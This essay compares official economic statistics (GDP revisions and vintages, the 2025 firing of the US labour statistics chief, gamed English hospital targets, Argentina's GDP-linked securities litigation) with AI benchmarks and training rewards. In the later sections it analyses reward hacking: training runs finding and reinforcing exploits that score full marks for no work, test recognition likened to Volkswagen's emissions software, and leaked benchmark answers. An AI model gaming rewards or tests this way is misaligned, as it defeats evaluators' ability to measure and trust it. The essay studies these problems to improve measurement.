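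Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US gross national product, a close relative of GDP, behaved mostly like news. Their earlier work with David Runkle had found that revisions to the money supply looked more like noise. Revisions to a real series can mix the two. However, Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved*, later found that revisions to several major US series were partly predictable.

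### Vintages

A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given publication date. The GDP vintage from 15 May 2014 shows growth of +0.1% for the first quarter of that year, and the vintage from 15 July shows −2.9%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps a real-time data set of such vintages, built by Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, with one column for each date. Researchers can use it to see what data were available to forecasters on a given date.

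Without vintages, a researcher can easily give a forecasting method information from the future. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested how well an official American index of leading indicators predicted industrial production. The revised index seemed useful, but the figures that forecasters had actually had did much worse. The index's compilers had changed its components and weights over the years, knowing which ones would have worked.

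Judging a forecast against a later figure causes a different problem. Suppose that in April 2014 one forecaster predicted first-quarter growth of 0% and another predicted −2%.

| Judged against | Error of the 0% forecast | Error of the −2% forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate (+0.1%) | 0.1 points | 2.1 points | 0% |
| Third estimate (−2.9%) | 2.9 points | 0.9 points | −2% |
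| July 2015 revision (−0.9%) | 0.9 points | 1.1 points | 0% |

The winning forecast changes twice, even though the forecasts themselves stay the same. Later figures are usually closer to the truth, so preferring them is reasonable as long as whoever runs the comparison chooses the vintage before seeing the forecasts.

### Rules that protect the figures

US government rules require agencies to publish the release dates of their main economic figures in advance. As a result, officials can't hold back a bad number until after an election, and an unscheduled revision attracts attention.

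Users who know the revision schedule can still be surprised by the size of a revision. In September 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed its estimate of the economy's size at the end of 2021 from 1.2% below its pre-pandemic level to 0.6% above. Lievesley (2024), in *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority*, found that users would have been less surprised if they had better understood the limits of the data. She recommended that the ONS better explain the uncertainty around its figures and consult users before making substantial changes.

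Under the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994, agencies should choose methods on professional grounds and publish their sources and methods. They may also comment publicly when somebody misuses their figures. The first principle, quoted by Lievesley, requires agencies to make statistics available "on an impartial basis". The principles are not legally binding, so each country has to put them into its own law.

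Limits on early access stop ministers from preparing a favourable story, and traders from profiting, before the figures are public. In July 2017 the ONS ended early access to its statistics in all but exceptional cases. Lievesley was surprised to learn that other British departments still allowed it. The US president's advisers receive the jobs figures the evening before publication. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before publication, Donald Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the figures, and traders correctly guessed that they were good.

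Kroese argues that the law must also protect statistical offices from outside interference and let them decide what to publish, and that they need enough money. The BLS's budget has fallen by 22% since 2010 after inflation. Even if it never alters a figure, a government can weaken a statistical office by giving it too little money to follow up on missing replies.

### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

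On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported 73,000 new jobs for July and cut its figures for the previous two months by a combined 258,000, from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. The same day Trump ordered the firing of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump orders firing of government labor data chief*.

CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* reported Trump's claim that the commissioner had "faked the Jobs Numbers", but found no evidence that the agency had set out to undermine him. She couldn't easily have faked them, because the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). The revisions were large but arrived on the usual schedule.

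McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, but the law that sets the term also lets a president end it early, so it gave her little protection. The BLS is part of the Labor Department. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*, it "largely functions as an independent institution", though much of that independence was a matter of custom.

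Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting head. Trump nominated the economist E. J. Antoni ten days after the firing and withdrew the nomination in September after criticism, according to the *Erika McEntarfer* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. He later chose Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the BLS in 2015. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that the Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. By then, the agency had gone a year without a confirmed commissioner.

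There is some evidence that the staff carried on as before. On 9 September 2025, under its acting head, the BLS published a preliminary benchmark revision that lowered the job total for March 2025 by 911,000, which was even less welcome than the figures that led to McEntarfer's firing. The damage may come later and be hard to see. Future commissioners will know that McEntarfer was fired after publishing a large downward revision, and anyone who dislikes a jobs report can now say that the president fired her and chose her replacement.

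### Waiting times in English hospitals

Independent statisticians can't do much about figures that are wrong when they arrive. In the 2000s the English health service put heavy pressure on hospital managers to meet targets, including one for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed by researchers said this had happened.

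The figures come from a 2006 study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, which Thomas and Uminsky (2020) summarise in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations to move staff to the emergency room, some kept patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds.

Bevan and Hood compared this with three patterns in the gaming of Soviet production targets. Managers held back output because doing too well would raise next year's target, which Bevan and Hood sum up as "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%". Performance also bunched around the target, and managers neglected whatever the target didn't measure. The cancelled operations are an example of this neglect and of Goodhart's law.

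Some of the 21-point gap may not be due to gaming, since patients can misremember how long they waited or count from a different moment. But the survey was useful because the hospitals, which the government was judging by the results, did not help collect the data.

### Argentina's inflation figures

In 2007 Argentina's government intervened in the national statistics institute, INDEC, and interfered with its statistics. According to Kroese, private analysts by that year put inflation at up to three times the official rate, the institute lost its credibility, and capital left the country.

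Understating inflation can also overstate growth, because statisticians calculate real growth by removing price rises from the growth in spending. The IMF came to doubt Argentina's inflation and growth figures. Picken (2023), in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, a judgment of the English High Court, records that the IMF formally censured Argentina in February 2013. The IMF's main complaint about the GDP figures was that an outdated method made output look too high. It had been pressing Argentina since 2011 to change its base year from 1993 to 2004.

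A base year supplies the fixed prices at which statisticians value each year's output, so that inflation doesn't count as growth. When an office changes the base year, it usually also updates which goods and services it counts and how. International guidance recommends doing this every five to ten years. Kroese notes that Nigeria waited 20 years and then found that its economy was almost 60% bigger than previously estimated.

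### A debt that paid out on growth

Argentina's new base year mattered to investors because the country had issued securities that paid more when the economy grew. After its default in 2001, Argentina swapped old debt for new bonds worth much less. Some creditors thought its growth forecasts were too pessimistic, so in 2005 and 2010 it added the GDP-linked securities to make the offer more attractive. They run until 2035, and the euro version has a face value of €18.9 billion. Payments depended on a published number, much as AI training depends on a reward, and the debtor's own statistics institute produced that number.

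The contract contained a table of expected GDP for every year to 2034, in 1993 prices. Holders received a payment for a given year only if all of these conditions held:

- actual GDP was above the figure in the table
- GDP had grown faster than the table implied
- total payments had not exceeded 48% of the face value

If Argentina met the conditions, it owed the holders 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the table's figure, converted into current prices and then into euros. For 2013, the table implied growth of 3.22%.

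In March 2014 INDEC published 2013 growth in 2004 prices, and its later releases that year put the figure at 2.93%. Argentina announced that it owed nothing. Payment was all or nothing, so about €1.33 billion depended on whether growth exceeded 3.22%. Four investment funds sued in London, where Argentina had agreed to settle disputes about the euro securities.

The case depended on how to read a clause that adjusted the table when the base year changed. The clause multiplied each year's figure in the table by a fraction, GDP "for such Reference Year" in the new prices divided by GDP for that year in 1993 prices. Argentina argued that the fraction should be calculated once, using 2012, and applied to every later year. That would raise all the figures by the same proportion and leave the required growth at 3.22%. The investors argued that each year needed its own fraction.

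| How 2013 is measured | Actual growth | Growth needed | Payment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1993 prices | 4.91% | 3.22% | Yes |
| In 2004 prices, with Argentina's single fraction | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
| In 2004 prices, with a fraction for each year | 2.93% | 1.26% | Yes |

Under the investors' reading, the result is always the same as with the old prices. Switching to 2004 prices multiplied measured growth by 1.0293 / 1.0491, or about 0.981. Using a separate fraction for each year multiplies the required growth by the same factor, so the factor cancels when the two are compared. The required growth becomes 1.0322 × 0.981, or about 1.013, which is close to the court's 1.26% once rounding is allowed for.

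The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024) gives the arguments on each side. Argentina objected that the investors' reading would tie payments to an outdated picture of its economy for 30 years, and might make it pay during a recession. Argentina also said this reading would force INDEC to keep up the old series after changing the base year, which no statistical office had ever done. The investors replied that a growth target set in one series can only be sensibly compared with growth measured in that series. Growth in 2008, for example, was 6.76% in 1993 prices and 3.10% in 2004 prices. They added that a single fraction would let Argentina affect its own debts by choosing when to change the base year.

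Picken ruled for the investors in April 2023, mainly because the contract's wording supported them. He awarded the four funds €643 million as their share of about €1.33 billion due to all holders, plus interest. The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal on 12 June 2024, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024).

The funds had also accused Argentina of producing the new figures in bad faith. Picken didn't rule on this because he didn't need to, and the known evidence is mixed. The IMF had demanded the new base year by March 2014, so Argentina had a legitimate reason for the change and its timing. But INDEC never published the fourth-quarter figures it had for 2013 in 1993 prices, and Argentina later told the court that it had destroyed the data needed to reconstruct the full-year figure. An expert for the investors had to estimate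 the 4.91% from three published quarters and a monthly index of activity.

A parallel case in the United States failed for a reason unrelated to GDP. The district court held that a contract clause barred the holders from suing in this way, according to Casemine's *Contingent GDP-Linked Payments Are Not 'Principal or Interest'* (2025).

The investors won in London but haven't collected most of their money. They received a €313 million guarantee that Argentina had deposited to appeal, according to Infobae's *La Justicia británica ordenó a la Argentina revelar activos* (2026), and the court has ordered Argentina to disclose assets abroad that they might seize. Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), issued by their lawyers, put the amount outstanding by March 2026 at about €1.6 billion, including interest. In September the investors were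 trying to register the judgment in the United States, according to El Cronista's *Una jueza de EE.UU. autorizó a un fondo buitre a embargar activos* (2026).

Picken also ordered Argentina to resume publishing GDP in 1993 prices, because later payments depend on it. Argentina has now produced that series for 2014 to 2024, and the investors dispute it. The court had told Argentina to stay as close as possible to its method of 2006 to 2012, but Quinn Emanuel says the new series starts from a 2013 level 12.5% lower than the one the court accepted. Payments depend on the excess over the table. The court's level for 2013 was 491 billion pesos, which is 118 billion above the 373 billion in the table. A level 12.5% lower would cut that excess by more than half, to 57 billion.

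In March 2026 the funds asked the High Court to rule that Argentina also owes payments for 2017, 2021 and 2022, which they estimate at €1.58 billion including interest. The judges will have to decide whether a series that INDEC abandoned in 2014 and rebuilt under a court order is still the one the contract refers to.

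## Where does the comparison with official statistics fail?

Statistical offices and AI evaluators both publish figures early, revise them later and deal with people who want the figures to look better. Statistical offices have had decades to develop safeguards, such as release calendars, vintages (records of the figures as they stood at each release) and published methods. If their problems are the same, AI developers and evaluators should be able to adopt those safeguards instead of inventing their own.

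Several authors make part of this argument. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, note that governments manage the economy with metrics such as inflation, and they want governments to measure AI just as systematically. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (2025), suggests weighting AI tasks by how people use AI, as statisticians weight prices by what people buy. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, goes furthest in practice by building a price index for AI services from benchmark scores.

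Others see AI as a special case, or look to other fields for lessons. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, see AI as unusual because "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) takes its lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, ask whether measures in economics, machine learning and ecology fail for the same underlying reason or only in similar-looking ways. The answer matters because a safeguard borrowed from one field helps in another only if the same thing goes wrong in both.

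### Decisions made on a first figure

The comparison fails because a wrong reward has already changed the model by the time anyone corrects it. When the BEA cut its estimate of US growth in the first quarter of 2014 from +0.1% to −2.9%, the revision did not change what had happened in the economy that quarter.

The best reply is that people act on first figures too. The Taylor rule, a textbook formula for interest rates, adds half a percentage point for every 1% by which output exceeds the economy's capacity. In 2023 the ONS raised its estimate of British output at the end of 2021 by 1.8% of the pre-pandemic level. If estimates of capacity had stayed the same, the formula would have given interest rates about 0.9 points higher. Those estimates would probably have risen too, making the error smaller, but nobody can change the rates set in 2021.

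Payments tied to a statistic are easier to correct than rewards in AI training. US Social Security benefits rise with consumer prices. After the Bureau of Labor Statistics found an error in its price index in 2000, Congress raised the December 1999 benefit increase from 2.4% to 2.5%.

So first figures can do lasting harm in both fields, but in AI training the mistake can also affect the next measurement. The BLS can still survey the same employers the month after a wrong interest rate is set. But a model that has learned an exploit produces few honest attempts for a corrected reward to reinforce.

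The developer also has an advantage over the central bank, because if it has a checkpoint from before the mistake, it can go back to it and train again.

### Who is trying to raise the number?

An early version of Thomas and Uminsky's *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes deep learning as by definition "a process in which a measure is the target". GDP, by contrast, adds up millions of people's decisions, and hardly anyone buys something in order to raise it.

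The comparison works better for managers with targets than for the economy as a whole. Governments judge some officials by a number, and those officials behave a lot like models. For example, English hospital managers held patients outside in ambulances to meet a waiting-time target.

Gasser and colleagues think AI differs even from those cases, because no human has to understand the test, devise a trick and carry it out. That is true of training rewards but less so of evaluations, which normally leave the model's weights unchanged. After an evaluation, developers decide whether to train on what they learned, so the score affects the model through their decisions, much as a target affects hospital wards through managers' decisions.

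The amount of searching for high scores also matters. The 2024 paper *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* formally analyzes the gap between a measure and the goal it stands for. If the gaps follow a bell curve, choosing the highest-scoring option does little harm. If a few gaps are enormous compared with the variation in the goal, higher scores among the top scorers can go with worse results on the goal.

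An exploit that earns full marks for no work creates an enormous gap between the score and the work done, and AI training is more likely than a hospital manager to find and use one. Suppose 1% of the possible ways to meet a target are exploits. A manager who considers ten ways has a 90% chance of finding no exploits, whereas a training run that samples 10,000 attempts will find about 100 and reinforce them. A manager who does find an exploit may also reject it because they care about patients, but the update rule uses only the reward.

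Volkswagen's diesel cars may be a closer parallel to AI evaluation than any official statistic. Gasser and colleagues recall that the company's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Like AI developers, Volkswagen had built the product being tested and wanted it to pass. Makers of aircraft and medicines are in the same position, so those industries are also worth studying for lessons.

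### Open methods and secret tasks

Under the United Nations principles, statistical offices should publish their sources and methods, but if an evaluator publishes its test tasks, they may end up in the next model's training data.

Statistical offices also keep secrets. They protect what each person or company tells them, and the United States releases individual census records only after 72 years. But they publish how they chose the sample, what they asked, how many people replied and how they filled in missing data. Evaluators could likewise publish who wrote the tasks, how they were chosen, how often the grader errs and how much scores vary between runs, without revealing any of the tasks.

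Many benchmarks don't follow even the practices of official statistics that don't require secrecy. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Roughly half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without clearly defining them.

The comparison still fails for the questions. A statistical office can publish its questionnaire because a household won't change its income after reading it. AI test tasks are often kept secret because models could be trained on them, so outsiders can't check them for mistakes. FrontierMath's many faults went unrepaired for well over a year while most of its problems were unpublished. Publishing a test's tasks once it is retired, as is done with old census records, would at least let others find the errors.

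### Does a new version measure the same thing?

The BLS revises its jobs figures towards a nearly complete count of the same jobs. Some benchmark corrections are similar, such as Epoch AI's repairs to FrontierMath's answer key, which gave a better measure of performance on the same problems. But when Artificial Analysis devoted half of its index to new or rebuilt tests, it changed what the index measures.

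The definitions behind official statistics also change. Coyle and Poquiz, economists at Cambridge, note that the 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts adds AI as a separate kind of asset. Even when a definition stays the same, it can come to cover less of what matters. GDP leaves out unpaid activity at home, so when people use free digital services to do something they once paid for, that activity drops out of the figures (Coyle 2025, *The urgent need for revolutionising economic statistics*).

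Statisticians are also used to baskets that change. Cowen expects that an AI index weighted by everyday uses, such as homework help and travel plans, would show very fast progress since 2022 and much slower progress from now on, because many everyday answers can't get much better. An index of hard mathematics problems would give a different result.

Using one basket for all years doesn't solve the problem. An unofficial inflation measure called the Reality Index applies 2024 spending weights to earlier years. Economist Writing Every Day's *The “Reality Index” of Price Inflation Isn’t Grounded in Reality* (2026) criticises this because the weights don't describe what people bought then. Applying today's AI evaluation weights, which heavily emphasise long tasks with tools, to the chatbots of 2022 would have the same fault.

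Official statistics and AI benchmarks change for different reasons. The basket of goods in a consumer price index changes when people buy different things, whereas benchmarks mostly change because models have started to pass them and designers choose new tasks that separate the current models. Statistical agencies don't replace the unemployment survey when unemployment falls to 3%. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that a trend in AI capability may therefore partly reflect how designers choose benchmarks.

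The essay's main complaint is that AI capability has no natural unit. Employment statistics do have one, because a job counts as one job in every month's figures. Epoch AI's index once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150. That change is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the size of the gaps between models depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes. METR measures capability in hours, but the size of an advance still depends on how hours translate into ability. If each extra hour is an equal step, the gain of about seven hours from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. If each doubling is an equal step, it was a little over one step out of 14.

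Zhu's price index covers what companies charged for access to their models from January 2025 to July 2026. The method closest to an ordinary price index, which follows the same models from month to month, gives a fall of about 7% a year. This misses most of the change, because new models arrive at about the same price as the ones they surpass. Zhu therefore estimated the models' capabilities from 4,605 benchmark scores and compared prices at equal capability, which gave a fall of about 40% a year.

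Ten benchmarks linked the older and newer parts of the capability scale. For nine of them, Zhu could check whether models of similar ability scored differently depending on when they came out. Six showed this difference, which could mean that answers had leaked into training data. Dropping the six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998). But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it cut the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of the price by 0.40 to 0.51. A cut of 0.40 would turn a fall of 55% a year into one of 33%. The third way gave a smaller cut, and its margin of error included zero.

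When a benchmark has a problem, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests asking which property remains valid: the ordering, the level or the concept it is supposed to measure. In Zhu's test the ordering remained valid. Statistical offices mostly publish levels and rates of change, so a valid ordering isn't enough for them. Zhu notes that Makridis and Brynjolfsson have proposed using benchmark scores to adjust software prices for quality, which the BLS does not do. If it did, leaked test answers could make software look cheaper and inflation look lower.

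### Testing the past again

AI evaluators have an advantage over statistical offices because they can run today's benchmark on any old model whose weights someone has saved. A statistical office that designs a better survey can't go back and give it to households in 2014.

In practice, many old models are no longer available, as METR found when it changed its tasks. Statistical offices can't measure the past again, so they keep records, but AI has no equivalent of the Philadelphia Fed's data set. Zhu recovered most past prices from web pages that the Internet Archive happened to have saved, and Forlini used the same archive to find the changes to OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra. Of the 3,208 models in Zhu's price data, 462 appear only in August 2026, when Zhu collected prices from live pages.

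Missing records can make a question impossible to answer. Zhu also asked whether the price of completing a task had fallen. That depends on how many tokens each model uses, which Artificial Analysis had measured only in July or August 2026. Zhu applied those counts to earlier months, so two-thirds of the observations rest on a later measurement, and the data couldn't establish that the quality-adjusted price had fallen. Rerunning the old models under their original settings would help, if that is still possible.

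### Who is allowed to measure?

*The Future of National Statistical Organisations* (Rahman 2025), a paper by staff of 12 statistical organisations, attributes the trustworthiness of these organisations to the laws and codes of practice that govern them. AI developers publish many of their own scores, and NTIA, a US government agency, warns that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. At OpenAI, according to Forlini, separate research teams calculate the scores and report them to a central team for publication. A statistical office might divide the work in the same way, but no law protects OpenAI's central team if the marketing department objects to a score.

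Whittlestone and Anthropic's Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments didn't measure AI, the private sector would fund measurement that suited narrow commercial interests. This has partly come true. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath. But non-profits such as METR and public bodies such as AISI also do much of the measuring. An older public example is NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and published how their accuracy varied between demographic groups.

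Self-reported scores also aren't always inflated. Epoch AI compared developers' claims on GPQA with its own runs and found that most matched closely. But the comparison covered one multiple-choice test and one model per developer, and long tasks with tools give a developer many more settings to choose from.

A legal mandate can also fail, since it didn't protect Erika McEntarfer's job or Argentina's inflation figures. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives. That would have helped Argentines more than a stricter statistics law, which their government could have ignored.

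Some organisations want public bodies to do more to evaluate AI. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* asks the US government to keep a benchmarking hub, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, offers itself as an independent judge of AI capabilities. But the BLS's greatest asset may be the records that employers have to file, and neither proposal would by itself provide an equivalent. An AI hub would have comparable records only if developers had to report to it.

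### A model rewarded on a growth figure

If a developer rewards a forecasting model for matching the first published growth figure and the statistical office later revises that figure, the error in the statistic also makes the reward wrong. The same number is then both an official statistic and the basis for the reward.

Let the reward be minus the squared error of the forecast. The model makes two attempts, forecasting *x* and *y*. The office first publishes *p* and later revises it by *v*. On the first figure, the first attempt leads the second by

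(*y* − *p*)² − (*x* − *p*)²

and on the revised figure by the same amount plus 2*v*(*x* − *y*). Take the forecasts of 0% and −2% for the first quarter of 2014 again. On the advance figure of +0.1%, the 0% forecast leads by 4.4. The revision to −2.9% makes *v* equal to −3, which adds −12, so the 0% forecast now trails by 7.6.

Over many questions, the errors may cancel. If nobody could have predicted the revisions from what was known at the time of the forecast, the extra term averages zero, and training on first figures teaches the same forecasts as training on final ones. Waiting for final figures might even make rewards noisier, because final figures vary more than first ones when revisions reflect new information. If revisions instead correct random errors, waiting makes rewards steadier.

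Revisions do harm when they are predictable, because the model learns the bias in the first figures. Aruoba found predictable revisions in several major US series. Before training, the developer can check for them by running the economists' test for news on old vintages and including in the test whatever information the model will have when it forecasts.

A country produces only 40 quarterly growth figures in ten years, so even random errors may not cancel in a real training run. They also don't cancel exactly under GRPO, because it divides rewards by their spread. For yes-or-no questions, random revisions can change the correct probability. Suppose that, given what the model knows, the first figure follows a bell curve around 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and later news adds an independent revision with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The chance that growth exceeds 2% is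 then 69% for the first figure and 66% for the final one.

Even after the reward is corrected, a model can still rely on outdated sources. According to an OECD article of July 2026, AI systems have no built-in way to detect that a source has been revised or withdrawn. The article cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research papers 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. A forecasting model could likewise keep using an old growth figure from its training text, or look one up, so it needs data labelled with publication dates as well as a sound reward.

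### Argentina's securities

The GDP-linked securities are the opposite case, because their payments depended on an official statistic and went wrong in ways that also occur in AI. The debtor's own statistics institute, INDEC, produced the statistic, much as developers grade their own models. Changing the base year changed the measure, as a new benchmark version does. INDEC also lost the data behind the old series, which resembles losing an old model.

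The late correction worked better for the investors than it would have for a model. The court could order Argentina to pay the money with interest, though collecting it has been slow, but no such payment can undo what a model has learned. The investors' protection came from a clause, written years earlier, that set out how to adjust the contract if the measure changed, rather than from statistical independence.

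Contracts based on AI scores would need the same kind of clause. A buyer might promise a supplier a bonus if its model reaches 60% on a benchmark, and the model scores 45%. The maintainers then find that a third of the benchmark's answers were wrong, and the correction raises every score by half, which brings the model to 67.5%. If the threshold stays at 60%, the supplier gets the bonus without having improved the model. If the threshold is converted too, which is how the court read Argentina's contract, it rises to 90% and the supplier gets no bonus.

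Neither result is obviously fair. A buyer who wanted a model that solves 60% of sound problems had one from the start. The parties have to decide in advance whether they are promising a score on one version of the test or the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Which practices carry over?

Statistical offices often check a cheap measure against a small, careful one. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) recommends this method to economists who use AI to collect data, and it also suits evaluations. Suppose a grader passes 700 of a model's 1,000 attempts. People then read a random 100 and find that the grader wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed three. The grader's pass rate was four points too high, so the corrected score is 66%. The standard error is about 3 points, compared with nearly 5 if the evaluators had used only the 100 careful readings.

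The same correction cannot repair training rewards, because a change that applies equally to every attempt has no effect in GRPO. Statisticians can correct a total without knowing which replies were mistaken, but training uses each score separately, so the developer would have to know which attempts the grader got wrong. This explains most of the differences in the table.

| Statistical practice | For evaluation scores | For training rewards |
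|---|---|---|
| Keeping every vintage | Yes, along with the model's saved answers | Yes, along with the grader version and checkpoint |
| Announcing revisions in advance | Yes | Little use, since outsiders rarely see rewards |
| Publishing methods | Yes, without the tasks | Yes, as in a Reward Report |
| Linking old and new versions by running both for a while | Yes for rankings, with caution for rates of progress | Only to find errors, since the weights need more training |
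| Correcting a cheap measure with a checked sample | Yes | Only to decide whether the grader is good enough to use |
| Testing whether revisions are predictable | Yes | Yes, when the reward depends on a later outcome |
| Publishing now and correcting later | Yes, if the old score stays visible | Only with a checkpoint to go back to |

In medicine, some companies already announce revisions in advance. Under US guidance, they submit a plan for AI-enabled medical devices that states what they will change later and how they will check the changes. Gasser and colleagues, who describe this guidance, also want every major evaluation to expire unless someone revalidates it, which is stricter than anything statistical offices do with GDP.

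AI benchmarks would probably fail the test for predictable revisions, because corrections have tended to raise scores. A statistician who saw this pattern would look for bias in the original scores or in how the maintainers search for errors.

Seasonal adjustment doesn't apply to scores or rewards because it relies on a pattern that repeats every year. The more serious problem is that AI has no nearly complete count to revise scores and rewards towards. The closest equivalent would be a record of how models perform in real work, such as OpenAI's figures on its own research agents, which the company collects itself. Brookings proposes an index that would combine statistical surveys with AI providers' usage records to track adoption by sector and region. Statistical offices could run it with existing methods, but it would measure how much people use AI rather than how well AI does the work.
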